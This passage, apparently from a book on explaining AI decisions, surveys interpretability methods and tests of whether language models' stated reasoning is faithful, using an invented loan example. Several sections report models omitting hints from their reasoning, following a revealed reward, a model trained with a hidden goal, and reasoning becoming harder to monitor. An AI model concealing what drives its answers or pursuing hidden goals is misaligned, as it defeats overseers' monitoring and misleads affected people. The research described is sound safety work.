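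The published figures count exchanges, which does not show how much a student model learned from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic now attributes campaigns to seven laboratories, but that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector overall. The accusers are also the injured companies and their government. Determining how much of the students' ability came from the teacher would require comparing students trained with and without the disputed data, and the accused companies are best placed to do this.

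The agencies say that DeepSeek's campaigns targeted reasoning capabilities in particular. That would make sense because a worked solution, like a gradient, gives someone copying a model more to learn from than a bare answer does. A company that shows customers its model's reasoning so that they can check it also gives rivals better training material.

Anthropic also warns that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against helping to make biological weapons. This is plausible because a student learns to match its teacher on the requests the copier sent. If few of those requests were dangerous, the student has seen few refusals to imitate. It could then agree with its teacher on almost every request and still lack the safeguards, just as the rival's copy of the loan model lacked the address rule.

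## Taking the model apart

A rival who copies the lender's model through queries never sees its code or weights. The lender has both and could give them to Ben or to a court. That might have been enough to explain older, hand-written decision software, but most of the work of explaining a learned model would remain.

### What code and weights contain

Suppose the lender's model is a neural network. One part of the source code trains the network on past loans, and another computes its output for a new application. Neither part contains the two-year address rule, and much the same code could run a network that recognises birdsong. An auditor could use the code to check which fields the network receives, but the rule is in the weights, so Deeks's doubts about disclosing source code are well founded here.

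A person can read the weights of a tiny network. In the three-unit version of the loan model, the unit that switches on when i − 2d is at least 20 has a weight of 1 on income, −2 on debt and 0 on time at the address. Qwen3-8B, a language model that anyone can download, has about eight billion weights, and reading them all at one per second would take about 250 years.

Even a patient reader would learn little from reading the weights one by one, because single weights rarely mean anything on their own. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, give two reasons why it is hard to read a network like a computer program. One is that neurons (another word for units) are often polysemantic, which means that each takes part in different computations in different contexts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more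 concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

The other reason remains even after analysts have rewritten the network in terms of cleaner components. The connections between those components have to share a narrow channel, and some of them are interference, which is useless or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two components can be strongly connected even though they are never active together. It is as if the lender's weights strongly linked students to farm loans when no student had ever applied for one, and somebody reading the weights mistook the link for a lending rule.

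### Rules from the hidden layers

The decompositional methods of the 1990s mostly suited networks with few layers. DeepRED, from 2016, extended rule extraction to deep networks, and ECLAIRE, from 2021, is a faster and more accurate successor. Hemker, Shams and Jamnik (2023), in *CGXPLAIN*, describe the approach these methods share:

1. Run the training records through the network and note the activations in each hidden layer, together with the network's outputs.
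2. Have a decision-tree program learn rules that predict the outputs from the activations, such as "refuse if unit 7 is above 0.4 and unit 12 is below 0.1".
3. Replace the conditions on hidden units with conditions on earlier layers until the rules mention only the inputs. ECLAIRE does this term by term rather than rule by rule.

The replacement in step 3 is never exact, and its errors carry over from layer to layer. The result can contain thousands of rules, and the tree programs may produce different rules each time they are run on the same network.

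Hemker and colleagues' method, CGX, starts from rules that it learns from the network's outputs alone, and uses the hidden layers only to correct them. For example, the surrogate that approves everyone with an i − 2d of at least 20 agrees with the lender on 98% of applicants but wrongly approves 20 recent movers. CGX would look for a pattern in the hidden layer that predicts these errors. All 20 occur when unit B (i − 2d of at least 20) is on while unit A (at least 30) and unit C (two years at the address) are off. In terms of the inputs, this means that i − 2d is at least 20 but below 30, and t is below 2. CGX drops corrections that don't help, but it would keep this one because refusing those applicants raises fidelity to 100%.

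Hemker and colleagues compared CGX with ECLAIRE and several query-only methods on five datasets. Fidelity rose by 1 to 2%, and the rules had over 80% fewer terms than those of the best earlier decompositional methods. They conclude that a model's internals are particularly useful on harder tasks, while querying is enough on simple ones. On the artificial XOR task, the hidden layers added nothing because the query-only version of CGX had found almost the exact thresholds behind the data.

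The fidelity figure is weaker support for opening the network than it looks, because on most datasets the gain of 1 to 2% already appears in the query-only version and so comes from a better rule-learning program. A lender who has the weights may as well use them, but should first try a good surrogate and count its errors.

### Following one output backwards

Gradient methods and relevance propagation also need the weights, but they explain one output at a time. Relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed, then divides each unit's share in the same way until it reaches the inputs:

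Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ / Σₘ aₘwₘₖ) Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j, wⱼₖ is its weight on unit k in the layer above, Rₖ is the share that unit k has received, and the sum over m covers all the units that feed into k.

The loan network shows how both can go wrong. Its output unit computes 2A + B + C and approves at 2. Ben's i − 2d is 26 and he has one year at his address, so only B is on and his score is 1. The gradient is zero for every input, because no tiny change would switch a unit on or off. Relevance propagation gives the whole score to B and then divides it between income and debt, which contribute 50 and −24 to B's sum of 26. Income gets about 1.92, debt about −0.92 and the address nothing, even though the address decided his case. The method divides up only the score Ben received, and unit C added nothing to that score because he had moved.

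DeepLIFT avoids this by comparing the case with a reference input, such as an applicant with five years at the address, for whom C would be on. The explanation then depends on the reference, just as a SHAP explanation depends on the baseline.

In image recognition these methods produce heat maps, which for some years researchers judged largely by whether they looked sensible. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested the maps by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and drawing the maps again. Plain gradients gave different maps, as they should, but guided backpropagation, a popular refinement, gave nearly the same ones. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that barely changes cannot be showing what the trained network learned, and mostly traces the edges in the picture instead.

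Some newer tools still use these techniques. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "lens" that averages gradients over many positions in many texts to read out which concepts a language model represents partway through its computation. The latest version discards groups of positions with noisy gradients and uses relevance propagation for the backward step. In their early tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessors.

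### Features instead of neurons

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer what a network computes, and most of its current tools were designed to get around polysemantic neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the activations x at one point in a model and rebuilds them as a sum:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Each dₖ is a fixed pattern across the neurons, called a feature, and aₖ is how active that feature is at the moment. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, so that only a few features are active at once. There can be many more features than neurons.

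After training, a person or another model names each feature by looking at the texts where it is most active and deciding what they have in common, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes. Since a sparse autoencoder can have millions of features, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* uses language models to name them. A label like "Texas" is therefore a guess from examples, and the feature may have other uses.

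Some researchers now doubt that the extra network is necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. That evidence came largely from an image network called InceptionV1, whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. With later improvements in architecture, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the general claim a working hypothesis.

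Goodfire also has evidence from language models. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, as reported in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026). According to the same reply, nobody outside the big laboratories can tell whether this holds for models whose architecture is secret. If it does, researchers could skip a step that introduces much of the error in the traces below.

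### A trace from Dallas to Austin

A circuit is a group of features that act on one another to produce some behaviour. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to draw the circuit behind a single output as an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

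A language model of this type has attention layers, which move information between words, and layers of neurons, which process the information at each word. The method replaces the neurons with the features of a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the neurons' output. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later layers. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active at a typical word.

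Every arrow in the graph runs from one active feature to another and has the strength

A = a × w

where a is the activity of the source and w is the weight of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. To get sums this simple, the researchers freeze the attention layers, which means they take as given which words the model draws information from. Whatever the features fail to reproduce goes into the graph as "error nodes", which have arrows out but no interpretation.

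Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It might have worked this out or simply have memorised a similar sentence. The graph, after the researchers had grouped and labelled its features, showed this:

1. "Dallas" activates Dallas features, which activate Texas features.
2. "Capital" activates features for capitals, which activate a group labelled "say a capital" because it favours the names of capitals as the next word.
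3. The Texas group and the "say a capital" group together activate "say Austin", which makes "Austin" the likeliest next word.
4. A shortcut also leads from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

The account so far describes the replacement, which might work differently from Haiku, so the researchers settled on their labels and then intervened in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku continued with words that weren't capitals. They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the California features. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed Texas and activated California, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

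The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because nothing in the Dallas prompt suggests Sacramento and a memorised "Austin" would not have changed to it. Some of the effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the technique fixes the values of early layers, which guarantees that features there respond as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

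### How much of the computation a trace covers

The Dallas example is a success that the researchers chose to present. They report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the published diagrams cover a small fraction of what the model does. Ameisen and colleagues measured the coverage in several other ways.

| Measure | Result | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
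| Replacement predicts the same next word as the original | 50% | An 18-layer test model |
| Error in reproducing the neurons' output | 11.5% | The 18-layer model |
| Error in reproducing the neurons' output | 21.7% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Completeness: inputs to important nodes that come from features, not errors | 0.80 | One example graph |
| Replacement score: influence that runs from the prompt to the output through features alone | 0.61 | The same graph |

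The 50% figure comes from a fairly hard test. The test excludes words that the original model predicts with at least 80% confidence, and the replacement model must run by itself, so its errors accumulate from layer to layer. In an attribution graph, error nodes correct each layer, so the output matches the original model's exactly. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it isn't evidence that the mechanism is right.

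A full graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers also freeze attention, so a graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why it moved. It therefore misses explanations that depend on how the model chose where to attend.

The transcoder can also misrepresent the steps a model takes to reach its output. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* used a toy model with a known mechanism and found that a transcoder could rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps while still matching the outputs. The usual penalty on feature activity can encourage this, because one feature that writes to many layers incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of features. Ameisen and colleagues noticed something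 similar in an example about the capital of Denmark. Using a separate transcoder for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in turn, but the cross-layer version hid this interaction.

For the Dallas trace, this casts more doubt on the direct path from Dallas to Austin than on the intermediate Texas step. A method that tends to erase intermediate steps is unlikely to have added a false one, and the Sacramento test is separate evidence for the Texas step. The direct path could be real, or it could be a longer chain whose intermediate steps the transcoder left out.

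### From one prompt to a whole model

An attribution graph explains one output for one input, while the rules that ECLAIRE extracts from a network describe its behaviour on every input. Taking a model apart can therefore produce either a subject-centric or a model-centric explanation, as in Edwards and Veale's grid.

The same features can help explain both a single output and how the model works in general. The activity a of a feature depends on the prompt, but the weight w between two features does not, so researchers can study the weights directly. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, Haiku has features that represent the rough size of the answer and others that work like a lookup table for the last digit, where a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.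 The connections between the features describe how the model adds in general, and the graph for 36 + 59 is one instance.

Addition is a narrow domain, and across the whole model interference weights obscure the meaningful connections. Ameisen and colleagues reduced the problem by giving more weight to connections between features that are often active together, and many more connections then made sense. But the explanation then also depends on which texts the researchers used to count the activity, much as an importance score depends on who applied for loans.

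### Turning activations into text

Reading attribution graphs requires training, but another group of tools turns a model's activations into ordinary sentences. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open questions about another model's activations. This requires example activations paired with questions and answers, which are hard to obtain because nobody knows in general what an activation contains.

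Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way around this in May 2026. They make two copies of the model. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to recover h. Training reduces the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. A description counts as good if it lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation, so no one has to supply a correct answer. Both copies start by learning from summaries, written by Claude, of the text before the activation. At that stage the descriptions account for 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and after full training for 60 to 80%.

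This objective doesn't require a description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could have learned to communicate in a code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to behaviour. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system's instructions revealed a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers took the description of an activation, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model at a single point. Odd answers became much more common. This is better evidence than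 a similar experiment with a rhyme, because the edit did not mention which number to give. In the rhyme experiment, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, and the poem changed to match about half the time.

Individual statements in the descriptions are often false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and statements that recur at several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. But these findings concern statements about the text, which anyone can check. People want the tool for statements about what the model was computing, and the findings may not apply to those.

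Critics raise the more basic objection that a verbaliser might just rewrite the text near the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion. A good test therefore needs information that is not in the text. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Describing the difference between such a model's activations and those of the original revealed the word in most cases. A clever reader might guess some words from the hints, so this doesn't fully answer the objection. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) guards against it more carefully. One of its tasks is to identify the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English, and as a check it also asks the model directly, in 32 phrasings.

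The tools do less well at detecting that extra training has made a model broadly misaligned, a task closer to practical safety work. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* reports that the tools beat a method that uses only the models' outputs but trailed the best existing methods for comparing two models.

### Why Anthropic stopped aiming for complete accounts

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term programme of fully understanding networks by decomposing them. The team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a network has proved difficult to reach. Tools that turn activations into text have proved workable, and Anthropic now uses them to monitor its deployed models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line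 of defence.

One reason for the hurry is that developers have relied on reading what a model writes while it works, and that writing is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey also mentions investigations into real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on other people's computers, where the question is often what was happening inside the model when it acted.

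A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems whose solution it could measure. Rules written today should not require a complete account of a large network, because the people best placed to produce one have turned to other work. Their change of course does not show that complete accounts are impossible, and Cammarata draws nearly the opposite conclusion about the field's prospects.

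### What queries cannot show

The lender's formula and its three-unit network give the same decision for every possible applicant, so only someone who looks inside can tell which one is running. Ben has no reason to care, because he would get the same decision from either. How a model reaches its output matters more when people cannot try every input, as with a language model, or when they want to know what led to the output.

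In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the tool's result. The answer alone didn't show whether the model had overlooked the discrepancy or deliberately corrected the tool without saying so. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and later used that result. They also suggested that it registered the discrepancy only as it gave the answer. An attribution graph supported the first point, with features for "ends in 91" active from the original question onwards and outweighing those for "ends in 92".

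A model's internals can also reveal its general tendencies. Researchers trained one model to pursue a hidden goal, which showed in dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that automated auditors who could read the model's activations as text, but had no access to the data that taught it the goal, identified the goal in 12 to 15% of attempts. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability methods. The auditors still failed in most attempts with the tool, even though the model was known to have a hidden goal.

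An audit that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence that the model has none. Lindsey and colleagues make this point about attribution graphs, which they think would very likely miss some computation that matters for safety.

These methods all require access to the model's weights. Anthropic could trace Claude because it owns Claude, while outsiders have to work with open models or ask permission. The methods also take a lot of computation. Researchers first have to train the transcoder or verbaliser, and a verbaliser then generates hundreds of tokens to describe each activation, which is too slow to use on every word of a long conversation.

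A trained person takes one to two hours to read an attribution graph, not counting follow-up tests. The invented lender refuses 420 of its 1,000 applicants. If it had used a language model for those decisions, reading a graph for every refusal would take 420 to 840 hours. At the success rate that Lindsey and colleagues report, about 315 of the refused applicants would still not get a satisfactory explanation.

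## When a language model explains its own answer

Tracing the circuits behind 420 refusals would take hundreds of hours, but a lender that used a language model could ask it for its reasons and get a reply in ordinary sentences within seconds. An applicant could also ask further questions. Some early expert systems offered a simple form of this. *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that answered simple English questions about its advice by going back over its own rules. A language model has no such list of rules. It generates its reasons in the same way as any other text, so nothing guarantees that they match what produced the answer.

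### Before the answer, after it, or as a what-if

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, comes before the answer. It can influence the answer because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. A justification is written after the answer, when somebody asks why, so it cannot have influenced that answer. In a self-generated counterfactual, the model names a change to the input that would have led it to a different answer. The model usually writes this change down without searching for it, so the change is a prediction that someone still has to test.

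All of these explanations are subject-centric. The other axis, how an explanation is obtained, needs a new value for them because the model itself generates them. Dhar and colleagues' 2025 scheme still leaves them out because it is for models without "self-explaining capabilities". In Deeks's tree, which sorts explanations by what they are meant to describe, written reasoning and justifications would go in the decompositional branch and counterfactuals in the exogenous one.

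*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for doubting self-explanations. Language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. Asking a model to explain a decision can change the decision. Models also tend to agree with their users and to invent facts, either of which can produce a coherent but misleading account.

### A plausible reason for refusing Ben

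Suppose the lender has trained a language model on its past decisions, and the model now makes the same decisions as the old formula. It reads each application and writes a short paragraph of reasons. Someone submits Ben's record, then two altered versions of it.

| Record | Decision | Reason in the model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Income 50, debt 12, one year at the address | refuse | Debt at 24% of income is too high |
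| The same, with two years at the address | approve | Debt at 24% of income is manageable |
| The same as Ben's, with a debt of 11 | refuse | Debt at 22% of income is too high |

The first reason sounds like ordinary banking practice, and Ben would probably believe it. Debt does affect the model's decision, since it would have approved him with a debt of 10. But the second row shows that the model has no rule against debts of 24% of income, and neither paragraph mentions the address. Ben also asked for the smallest change that would have got him the loan, and the third row tests the model's answer, which was to reduce his debt to 11.

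Researchers use similar checks on real models. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) sorts existing tests of written reasoning into those that check whether the text discloses what influenced the answer, those that check whether the answer depends on the text, and those that check whether single steps matter.

### Influences that the reasons leave out

In the standard disclosure test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

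*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended this test to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the hint was acknowledged in the reasoning in 69.7% of them. Across models, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was 79.4% when the hint was a supposedly stolen answer key, but 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

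These rates depend heavily on the test, so a single percentage for "faithfulness" means little without the hint and the scoring rule. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its earlier figure, and Young thinks the more explicit wording of the hints is part of the reason. The definition of disclosure matters even more. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3% under a classifier that counted any matching phrase, but 53.9% under a judge that checked whether the reasoning relied on the hint.

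Young also compared the models' reasoning with the final answers users see. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models to select one answer, and a short answer leaves out most things. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer misses much of what is in the reasoning.

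In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for natural influences on a model's answers, rather than artificial ones such as a hint about an answer key. In one task, models decided loan applications. The researchers had one language model read a few applications and propose attributes that might affect a decision. For each attribute, a model then wrote two versions of up to 2,500 invented applications, one with the attribute and one without, and seven models decided them. The researchers reported an attribute as a hidden influence if it shifted approvals significantly and the models' stated reasons cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision differed between the two versions.

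Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. In one pair, adding one sentence about religion changed a refusal to an approval. The model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it refused, but as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved. Gemma 3 27B favoured applications that showed good English by 4.8 percentage points and formally written ones by 4.4, mostly without citing either factor.

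The effects are small, so none of these attributes would have mattered to most applicants. The rewritten applications may also have differed in more than the intended attribute, although a quality check removed 42% of the candidates for this reason. The method seems sound, since it detected 85% of the biases planted when the researchers secretly instructed a model to favour or penalise certain attributes. However, it can find only attributes that a person or model has proposed, and in Ben's case these would have to include time at an address.

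### Editing the reasoning

If written reasoning produces the answer, changing the reasoning should sometimes change the answer. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini changed after 74 to 88% of deletions on five of six tasks. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive, its answer changed after 0.1% of deletions. Kimi-K2.5 needed to write out its reasoning to solve most of a set of mathematics problems, solving 96% with written reasoning and 2% without it, yet deleting one sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time.

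Basu and Chakraborty call reasoning like GPT-5.4's decorative, but a low rate may also occur because a model has more than one sufficient reason for its answer. If a model refuses Ana because her income is low and her debt is high, and either reason is enough, deleting one will change nothing even if the model used both. Their results suggest this happens. In three models with low rates elsewhere, deletions changed 3 to 18% of answers on invented reviews with a single cue, but 28 to 35% on those with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story.

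In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a flawed argument for a different conclusion at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. To pass, the model had to keep its reasoning and answer consistent, or identify what was wrong before changing course, both with and without the insertion. The insertion also had to change the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer. Across 12 open models and 7,186 problems, 49.7% of outputs failed, mostly through inconsistency, as when the reasoning argues for one option and the answer gives another. Requiring a change seems too strict, because a model fails if it spots the flaw at once and reasons its way back to its original answer. But this can account for only a minority of the failures, since inconsistency caused most of them.

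Basu and Chakraborty credit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, with making the reasoning of o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 matter to their answers. But Han and colleagues found that adding such training can make reasoning less faithful even when accuracy holds up. Han and colleagues have better evidence on this because they compared versions of the same model family, whereas models from different companies differ in many other ways. They also left closed models out of their main results, partly because these models often treated inserted reasoning as something the user had written. That problem may also affect Basu and Chakraborty's figures for closed models.

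Accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these tests. Han and colleagues found only a weak link between right answers and faithful reasoning, and Liu and colleagues found the same with a different measure. Edits can also mislead. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma from a prompt can change a model's output, so a careful tester would repeat each run and compare the edit with a harmless one. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so there may be less text to edit in future.

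### Testing the model's own counterfactuals

A self-generated counterfactual is easier to check than a reason, because anyone with access to the model can submit the altered record in a new conversation. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models this way on three small prediction tasks. In one task, a model guessed from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers collected its answers for all 1,920 combinations of age and education, so they knew the smallest change that would flip each answer.

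When the researchers asked the models for a counterfactual, the suggested change flipped the answer in 97% of cases on the income task. But the changes were usually much larger than necessary. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 suggested the largest house in the data, with the most rooms and floors, 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the suggested changes were often too small, and only 36% of them flipped the answer on the income task. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest change 3% of the time when they weren't asked for it and 15% when they were.

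Ben's case shows why neither kind of answer helps much. The model's suggestion of a debt of 11 fails. Telling him to pay off everything he owed would have worked, but he would have repaid 10,000 more than necessary. Unstable answers do not explain the failures, because when Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, 91.4% of its failed suggestions failed every time.

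Larger models do better on at least part of this task. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models classify film reviews and pairs of sentences, edit each text to reverse their own verdict, and then classify the edited text. The share of edits that reversed the verdict rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also edited more of the words that people had marked as evidence. But when told to name the key evidence first, the models made smaller edits that were closer to the human choices and reversed fewer verdicts. A lender that judged explanations by how sensible they looked would choose this prompt and get less faithful explanations.

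### What stated reasons are good for

The most favourable evidence comes from a test of prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave a second model one case, such as a patient's record, together with the first model's answer. The second model then had to predict the first model's answer for a similar case that differed in one or two features. It did this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

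gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 80% to 86% thus scores 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, so every model's explanations helped. They also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This is evidence that a self-explanation is more than an outsider's guess, but it does not show how a model gets the extra information.

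Between 5 and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and steering it into four women. It let the car go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it steered the car into the men.

These results are compatible with the hidden influences in the loan study. An explanation can improve predictions for most cases and still omit an attribute that changes one decision in 25. Knowing that debt counts against applicants would help someone predict many of the lender's decisions, but not those for the 20 people who were refused only because they had moved.

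Meske and colleagues think that many users want to know why a recommendation makes sense as well as how the system reached it, and that self-explanations, unlike a list of weights, can tell them in words suited to their background. In their example, a hospital system recommends a lower dose of blood pressure medicine. A conventional explanation might list contributions of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for recent blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney tests. Their fluent version explains that the patient's blood pressure has been good and her kidney function has declined. This is much easier to follow, but it omits age, the second-largest contribution. If positive numbers favour the lower dose, it also presents blood pressure as a reason for lowering the dose when it was a reason against.

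Answers to follow-up questions carry the same risk. Ben could ask whether his recent move had mattered, and the model might answer that the decision rested on his debt. That answer would also be newly generated text, no more closely connected to the decision than its first explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather use language models to put the results of more faithful methods into plain words, with a check that the wording has not distorted them. The lender could answer Ben's question by resubmitting his record with two years at the address, and use the model only to write up the result.

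## What people understand from each kind of explanation

Only a test on people can show whether they understand an explanation, however faithful it is. Edwards and Veale cited such tests when they favoured subject-centric explanations over model-centric ones. They reported that people completed tasks far more effectively with subject-centric explanations, even when both kinds contained the same amount of information. They cite one article for this, *Explanation and verbalisation in a computer assisted search task* (Berry and Broadbent, 1987).

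A search task from the 1980s supports only part of the claim. It is evidence that people working with a computer's help do better when its explanations concern the case in front of them. People also tend to get such explanations when they can use them, so timing could account for some of the benefit. But the task involved no decisions about the participants, and a person can finish a search without knowing how a statistical model treats other people or whether it is fair.

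Later experiments measured at least four outcomes, which are easy to confuse:

- satisfaction: Ben likes his letter and finds it clear;
- perceived fairness: he thinks the lender treated him fairly;
- ability to predict the model: he can say what the lender would decide about his neighbour;
- quality of decisions: someone who works with the model, such as a loan officer, gets more cases right.

A friendly letter about Ben's debt that left out the address rule might do well on the first two and badly on the third.

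### Satisfaction

In *Features of Explainability* (2022), Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne measured both satisfaction and prediction in one experiment. They had 127 volunteers study a simple system that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some received causal explanations, which name the factor behind a decision, and others received counterfactuals. Those given counterfactuals predicted the system's decisions more accurately than people given no explanation, but no more accurately than those given causal explanations. They were still more satisfied with their explanations than the causal group was, and trusted them more. Researchers who measured only satisfaction and trust would have wrongly concluded that counterfactuals taught people more.

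Preferences also depend on the reader's work. The healthcare professionals in the study by Meske and colleagues consistently preferred explanations that fitted their clinical situation over technical information about the model. This finding can help designers get professionals to read explanations, but it does not show that the professionals treated patients better.

### Perceived fairness

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) tested four styles of explanation on invented cases, such as loan refusals and car insurance prices. The styles were input influence (a feature attribution), sensitivity (a counterfactual for each input), case-based and demographic. Veale, one of the researchers, had described the last two with Edwards.

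The effect of explanation style depended on whether people could compare styles. In one experiment, 325 online participants were split into five groups of 65, four of which saw a single style throughout while the fifth saw no explanations. Style made little difference to their ratings, with small exceptions. Another 65 participants saw the same person turned down by four lenders or insurers, each using a different style. Here style affected how fair people thought the process was and how appropriate they found the factors behind it. Participants rated case-based explanations lowest, and consistently below sensitivity explanations.

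Ben gets one letter from one lender, so the first experiment is closer to his situation. It suggests that the style of his letter would barely affect how fair he finds the refusal. The second experiment is closer to the situation of an applicant who shops around for credit.

Interviews with 19 other people suggest reasons for the ranking. Some objected to judging a person by someone else's record, since a past customer might have defaulted for reasons of their own. Sensitivity explanations appealed to people because they showed what an applicant could change to get a different decision. One interviewee thought a man's loan refusal was fair because the explanation told him that another £2,000 of income would have been enough. This should worry a regulator, because the explanation made the refusal seem fair without giving any reason to think that the income requirement was justified.

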